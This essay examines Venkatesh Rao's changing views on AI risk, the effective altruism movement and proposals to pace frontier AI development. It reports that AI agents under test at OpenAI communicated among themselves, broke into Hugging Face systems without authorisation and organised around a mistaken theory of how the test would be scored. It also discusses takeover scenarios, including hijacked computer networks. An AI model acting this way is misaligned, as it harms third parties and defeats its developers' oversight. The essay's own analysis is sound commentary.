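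A commenter replied that Rao was underestimating the importance of speed and copying. The commenter argued that one person can't take over a government, largely because it is hard to recruit others without getting caught, but an AI could work with copies of itself. As a deliberately modest example, the commenter described an AI that encrypted the hard disks of most of the world's computers. Rao said this too was ordinary engineering risk, like a reactor meltdown or a chemical leak. The commenter answered that people survive a meltdown and do things differently next time, but might not recover from an AI failure of this kind.

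Rao did not want to continue the debate. He compared it to one between creationists and evolutionists, with his opponents as the creationists, and said he had written the essay to mark the limits of his own interests. Someone on LessWrong had compared people who dismiss alignment to clever Christians inventing justifications for their faith.

The objection about consciousness defeats Rao's claim that a specially dangerous AI must have a point of view, because none of the four steps requires one. His own example of a virus also counts against him, since a virus experiences nothing and this one killed millions of people. He can still call it an ordinary risk, but then "ordinary" is little guide to how bad a risk might be.

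His complaint about extrapolation is more convincing. Progress at Go is not evidence of progress at politics or war, and anyone who predicts a broadly capable system needs evidence from more than one kind of task. His doubt that computing power can produce unlimited agency is also reasonable, and it doesn't depend on SIILTBness. But evolution is poor evidence for a limit near human level, because biological brains have constraints that data centres don't. Animals have to feed their brains on whatever they can find, and human babies' heads have to fit through the birth canal.

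The remaining dispute is mostly about whether humanity would get a second chance after an AI failure. Engineers made bridges and reactors safer by studying the ones that failed, and Rao expects the same to happen with AI. He repeated this view in a 2023 essay on the Titan, a submersible that imploded after its builder took risks with the design to save money. Bownds (2023), in *Managing the risks of AI in pragmatic ways*, reposted the ending, in which Rao again called "alignment" a not-even-wrong basis for managing risk. Other designers could learn from the Titan, but the people aboard had no second chance. According to the LessWrong argument, all of humanity would be in the passengers' position. Whether that is right depends on how capable AI systems become and whether they resist correction, and both questions can be studied without settling what it is like to be an AI system.

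Recent evidence counts more against *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* than against superhistory. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defines a common measure of AI, the time horizon, as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. By March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour on tasks that mostly involve software. In November 2026 the researchers' organisation, METR, reported that the abilities models need for AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Models that learned first from internet text can therefore carry out plans with many steps, whether or not they have a point of view. Rao could fairly reply that software is an unusually orderly part of the world. The evidence is less of a problem for superhistory, which never made competence depend on having a point of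 view.

### What Rao says now

Rao still thinks fears of superintelligent AI are confused, but he now gives different reasons. *Commodity Intelligence* (May 2026) begins with vgr_zirp, the chatbot built on his old writing. It kept holding long, dull conversations about things he neither knew nor cared about, because it was also drawing on the underlying language model's knowledge. He had to add filters based on what he didn't know. He concluded that language models deal mainly in commodity knowledge, which people have worked over for so long that it has become standard. In his view, talk of "general intelligence" confuses knowledge that is generally available with an ability to do everything.

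He applies this to a proof from that same month, in which an OpenAI system settled a problem Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. Rao concedes that the proof may have been beyond human mathematicians, but says that it rested on material they had been making familiar for eighty years. This may be true, but it doesn't limit what AI can do, since human mathematicians had the same material and had not found the proof.

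Rao also takes back part of what he said in 2022. He had said that a model trained on internet data would learn nothing about space or distance. He now thinks many subjects are "unexpectedly playable", meaning they contain enough hidden regularity for an AI to do well with data that looks inadequate. One of his examples is recovering three-dimensional shapes from flat photographs.

His view of AI agents has changed more. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to communicate with one another and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not authorised the attack, which fits the LessWrong claim that a capable system may pursue something its developers did not intend. In *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident Analyses*, written with help from AI and published at the end of August, Rao compares the reactions to James Thurber's story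 about a daydreamer who turns every small event into an adventure. Some commentators had described the agents as a civilisation, with leaders and sacrifices. Rao thinks the commentators started from real similarities and filled in the rest to fit the story. He says the agents did something similar when they organised themselves around a mistaken theory of how the test would be scored.

He finds no evidence that the agents invented an ultimate goal of their own, but he says they "clearly" planned autonomously and that they organised themselves to some extent. He accepts that much of the rationalists' reading of the incident is legitimate and deserves "serious updating". But he objects that they risk counting everything as confirmation, including the agents' mistakes, and he asks them to say what evidence would count against their theory. This is a much better criticism than the one he made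 in 2022, because the rationalists can answer it. He now calls anthropomorphism, the main charge in his earlier essay, an "insufficient" charge. He has not withdrawn the SIILTBness argument, but here he judges what the agents did without first asking whether they had a point of view.

*Our Eukaryotic Moment* (Rao, 2026) offers another replacement for the idea of superintelligence. About two billion years ago, simple cells began to combine into more complex ones. A bacterium that was good at producing energy came to live permanently inside another cell and became the mitochondrion, and at some point in this transition a nucleus formed around the cell's genes. Rao suggests that human culture is going through a similar change, with people as the mitochondria and AI as the nucleus. He points out that AI grew out of books, forums, jokes and other human writing, rather than arriving from outside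 like an alien. He still rejects the terms "super" and "general", which he likens to the epicycles that astronomers once added to keep the Earth at the centre of their models. By then he was using AI at every stage of writing the newsletter, so some of the wording may not be his.

In 2021 Rao described people attaching AI to their own minds. In his newer comparison, AI is at the centre and people supply the energy, as mitochondria do in a cell. Rao says this change is not obviously good or bad, but someone on LessWrong who worries about humans losing control could use the same comparison as a warning, because mitochondria gave up most of their genes to the nucleus and can no longer live on their own. The day after publishing the comparison, Rao endorsed frontier pacing, a proposal to control how fast the most advanced AI is developed, though he did so as an accelerationist.

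## Why did Rao come to see the rationalist movement itself as a risk?

On 13 September 2026, Rao endorsed frontier pacing, agreeing with many of the people whose fears about AI he had spent years dismissing. Four days later he published *EA Safety*, his main criticism of them as a movement. Its subtitle, "EA promises to solve AI Safety. Now we have two problems", adapts an old programmers' joke about people who attack a problem with the wrong tool. Others were asking similar questions, and in *Frontier Overhangs* the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) welcomed that week's debate about the philosophy and psychology behind doomsday views of AI.

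Rao's view changed because the movement grew; he says little to suggest that its ideas got worse. The rationalists built institutions that influence how companies develop AI, while he is still an individual blogger. He thinks they see him, if they think of him at all, as a harmless clown almost a generation older than they are. He used to find them harmless too, but now considers them "too big and consequential to safely ignore". He wrote the essay for readers who already share his view that the movement's power needs checks and balances.

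### The EA formation

Rao worries about what he calls the "EA formation". It includes effective altruism and the philanthropy around it, rationalism, longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority), research on existential risk, AI safety, AI governance and parts of the companies that build the most advanced AI. He thinks it is pointless to argue about who is a member, and cares instead about whether these ideas and methods have shaped someone and whether that person acts on them.

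A broad term is useful because it includes connections that someone counting only self-declared effective altruists would miss. Most of the founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been deeply involved in effective altruism and rationalism. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and some of that money will probably go to causes that effective altruists favour.

But the term also covers people who want opposite things. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, posted in late September, the LessWrong user rahulxyz (2026) advised readers to ignore whatever the AI companies say about risk. The heads of those companies had signed a statement in 2023 about the danger of extinction, and in this user's view they had since done almost nothing except speed up. If the formation contains both the companies and people who think they are acting in bad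 faith, its shared ideas can't fully explain what either group does.

### One cause for two effects

The movement's aims of giving effectively, reasoning clearly and preventing catastrophe all seem reasonable to Rao. He wants to know how a movement with such aims produced so much extreme thought and behaviour, and gained so much influence over how people think about the ethics of AI. He suspects both have the same cause, a style of moral reasoning joined to an unusually strong duty to act on its conclusions. The reasoning is abstract and formal, relies on little evidence, and is presented as applying to everything.

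For example, someone might reason that future people will vastly outnumber those alive today, so reducing the chance of extinction even slightly matters more than anything else they could do. This conclusion would have few consequences in a philosophy seminar, but a person who feels bound to act on it may change careers, give away a fortune or found a research institute, and may also start to believe that the stakes excuse almost anything.

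The hypothesis is plausible, but Rao would need comparisons to support it. Many religious and political movements have combined abstract doctrine with a duty to act, and most never gained much influence over a major industry. Effective altruists also had rich donors and friends in the right companies, which may help explain their influence. Rao had recently asked rationalists to say what evidence would count against their reading of the Hugging Face incident, and they could fairly ask him the same about this theory. One possible answer is that he would be wrong if people with similar money and access to technology, of whom Silicon Valley has many, behaved just as strangely without the philosophy.

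### Doubt inside a model and doubt about it

Rao accepts that rationalists are good at putting numbers on their uncertainty, but his best criticism is that they rarely doubt the framework that produces the numbers. They often begin an essay with an "epistemic status", a short note on how confident the writer is. Sarah Perry once parodied the habit with the status "clown on fire, jumping out of an airplane", which Rao says probably describes his own default.

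Suppose a foundation can fund either a village clinic or a research project. Its analysts expect the clinic to do 500 points of good. They expect the research to do 1,000 points of good if it succeeds and none if it fails, and they put its chance of success at 80%. Its expected value is 0.8 × 1,000, or 800 points, so they choose the research. Then a critic finds a flaw in the plan, and the analysts lower their estimate to 60%. The expected value falls to 600 points, so they still choose the research, even though they are much less confident that it will succeed. They would choose it at any probability above 50%.

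Suppose the villagers object. They say that the foundation promised them a clinic, and that a promise can't be measured in points. They also ask why the analysts get to award the points. Both objections question whether the foundation framed the problem rightly. They give the analysts no reason to lower their estimate from 60% to 55%, and revising it would not answer the villagers.

Rao thinks the movement protects premises about what counts as valuable, which futures matter, what evidence is admissible and who sets the priorities. He also thinks that when two values can't be measured on the same scale, the movement should limit where it applies its methods, but that it usually treats the difficulty as a problem for better analysis to solve.

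Effective altruists can reply that they do question their premises. Philosophers in the movement have written about moral uncertainty, and some suggest giving each moral theory a probability and weighting its recommendations by that probability. The foundation's analysts might give a 30% chance to the view that keeping promises comes first. Rao would probably regard this as the same habit applied to moral theories, since the analysts still decide which theories to include and how to trade them off. That is true, but the foundation has only one budget. Even if it refuses to compare the clinic with the research, it still has to choose between them, and it will have less idea why it chose as it did.

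Rao's point is therefore stronger as an argument about power than as one about calculation. A vote or an enforceable contract would make the villagers' objection count whether or not an analyst could quantify it, but more humility among the analysts would not.

### The forecasting record

The best evidence for the movement comes from the journalist Dylan Matthews, who used to share some of Rao's doubts. In 2015 he went to an effective altruism conference expecting to hear mostly about malaria nets and the treatment of farm animals, but the main panel was about AI taking over. He wrote in Vox that he feared a movement capable of great good was getting distracted by a technology that did not exist.

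In 2026 Matthews wrote that he had obviously been wrong. Several people he met at the conference had bet their careers on AI. Chris Olah went on to co-found Anthropic and largely founded the field that studies what happens inside neural networks. Amanda Askell shaped Claude's personality, and Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research, a prominent AI safety organisation. Matthews also cites the forecasts for 2025 that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made at the end of 2024. These were very accurate, except that both forecasters greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn.

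This record counts against Rao's complaint that the movement relies too little on evidence. Matthews points out that in 2015 the case for taking AI seriously had to rest on abstract reasoning and extrapolation, because OpenAI did not exist and nobody had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The people who reasoned this way did better than most computer scientists. Their success also suggests that they became influential because they started working on AI before nearly everyone else, which is a simpler explanation than Rao's.

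Matthews is not a neutral judge, because he now works for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a major funder of the movement. He also picks people whose bets turned out well, although he mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, as an example of speculation that went badly wrong. But anyone can check the forecasts, and AI progress has been faster than even many people in the movement expected.

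Still, a good forecaster of AI progress may have no special insight into what makes a future worth having, or who should choose it. Matthews doesn't claim otherwise. He says the people he met disagreed about the dangers, and he calls trusting them more a blunt rule. Because the forecasts are made within the model, their accuracy doesn't settle Rao's questions about the model itself.

Some effective altruists suggest that people who warned about AI may have made the race start earlier and go faster, by exciting future heads of AI companies about the technology and helping to launch OpenAI. If so, they were right about the speed of progress partly because they contributed to it, and Rao's joke about having two problems would be fair. Nobody can say with much confidence how the industry would have developed without them.

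### Too close to the companies

Rao worries that the movement has too much power over AI. Connor Williams (2026) makes almost the opposite complaint in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*. He thinks the movement has grown too close to the AI companies to restrain them, and too willing to hand the future to AI. In the same magazine, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks warns that utilitarians at AI companies, who judge actions by how much well-being they produce, might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful AIs.

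Both complaints could be true. A movement can strongly influence people's careers, donations and moral vocabulary, yet be unable to stop a company that employs its members and may soon fund its charities. The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) gives an example in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was worried enough about AI to call for slower development, but he did not delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

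Rao and Williams differ more about what should happen next. Williams wants humanists to take the lead, but Rao seems less impressed by the word "humanist". Two days after *EA Safety*, he published "Humanism without (All) Humans". According to its subtitle on his list of posts, Microsoft's version of humanism "puts corporate muscle behind an overweening class of bad AI philosophies". Microsoft and Williams may mean different things by humanism, but replacing one group of guardians with another would not meet Rao's demand for checks and balances.

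### Hoarding intelligence

In *Cognitive Mercantilism* (2026), Rao turns from the movement to "AI panic" in general. He had been reading Joyce Appleby's history of capitalism, which describes the older mercantilist belief that a country grows rich by accumulating land and precious metals at other countries' expense. He finds four beliefs that mercantilists held about wealth and that people now hold about intelligence.

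| | Mercantilists on wealth | "Cognitive mercantilists" on intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | There is a fixed amount, so one nation's gain is another's loss. | It sits in a limited number of brains, so companies and states should hoard talent and patents. |
| Ordinary people | The poor are unruly and need elites to govern them. | Less intelligent people will misuse intelligence, so those who already have it should control it. |
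| Demand | Only production and high prices matter. The poor are labour, not customers. | Only the production of intelligence matters. Most people are passive consumers. |
| Work | Most people are fit only for farm work, and would otherwise be useless mouths. | Most people do low-grade mental work, and automation would leave billions of useless minds. |

Rao answers the last belief with the history of farming. It once occupied about 80% of the population and now occupies very few people in rich countries, yet everyone else there is not idle. Rao can barely keep a houseplant alive, but he can buy a range of food that would have astonished an early modern peasant. He thinks most people could similarly stop being important producers of intelligence and become big consumers of it. Wanting new things may also make people more active. Appleby found that Britons increased their working year from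 about 250 days to 300 before the Industrial Revolution, partly by choice, to afford goods such as tea, sugar and Indian cotton.

The comparison with farming is weakest on income. People who left the fields could sell other kinds of work, much of it mental, and buy food with their wages. If AI does mental work more cheaply too, people will need something else to sell, or some other claim on the proceeds, before they can consume much intelligence. Rao can afford to be a bad gardener because people pay for his writing and advice. During the consumer revolution, enslaved people grew much of the sugar and tobacco that Britons chose to work for.

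The first parallel fits companies that hoard engineers better than it fits LessWrong. People there fear that companies will soon manufacture enormous amounts of intelligence, which is the opposite of believing that the supply is fixed. They also fear that AI systems will pursue goals of their own, a danger that has no equivalent in the case of wheat. The second parallel is more troubling for them, because limiting advanced AI to a few approved companies would give those companies great power over everyone else. But a person can support strict rules for a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses without thinking that the public is stupid.

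### Why a critic supports pacing

The proposal that Rao endorsed came from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies. In July 2026, in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. They asked for the ability to slow down but did not say when anyone should use it. By mid-September, several heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown after a leading Anthropic researcher resigned, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

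Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for pacing AI development. AI systems are increasingly helping to build their successors, which could make progress too fast for anyone to understand or control. The Hugging Face incident also alarmed him. He thinks that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable group of agents might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He says a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan starts with independent evaluators working inside each company. He then wants companies in democratic countries to agree on standards and limits, and democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian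 ones.

Rao (2026) published *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* the same weekend. Its subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", sums up his position by adapting the military saying "slow is smooth, smooth is fast". The saying means that people who rush make mistakes and end up taking longer. Amodei would give up some speed for safety, whereas Rao presents pacing as a way to go faster in the end, so someone can support it on his terms without believing in superintelligence.

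Amodei and Rao also read the main piece of evidence, the Hugging Face incident, differently. Amodei describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. Two weeks earlier, Rao had compared that kind of description to a daydreamer's embellishments.

Slowing down is faster in the long run only if people use the time to learn something. Avoiding a bad accident would be worth some delay, because one could damage public trust in the industry for years. Avi Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, reaches a conclusion similar to Rao's through a separate argument about competition with China. He thinks pacing may slow the United States little or not at all overall, because its main advantage is having about nine times as much computing power, not a research lead of a few months.

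Rao's essay on mercantilism also suggests an objection to pacing. Companies that agree to hold back better AI are controlling the supply of intelligence, and they may profit from it. Thompson accepts that their concern may be sincere, but adds that a slower pace would also give them time to deal with problems their own rapid progress has created. Rao could answer that limiting the newest models need not stop anyone from using existing ones.

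Rao and Amodei may no longer agree once pacing is precisely defined. Anton Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, which makes it easy to support. Details began to appear at the end of November. Michael Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Amodei now wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed part of the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

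In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and he still rejects a complete pause. Eli Lifland (2026), replying for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that developers should pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years. An accelerationist could accept a 14-day wait, and perhaps a 90-day one, in exchange for smoother progress, but probably could not accept Lifland's timetable without also accepting most of his reasons for it.
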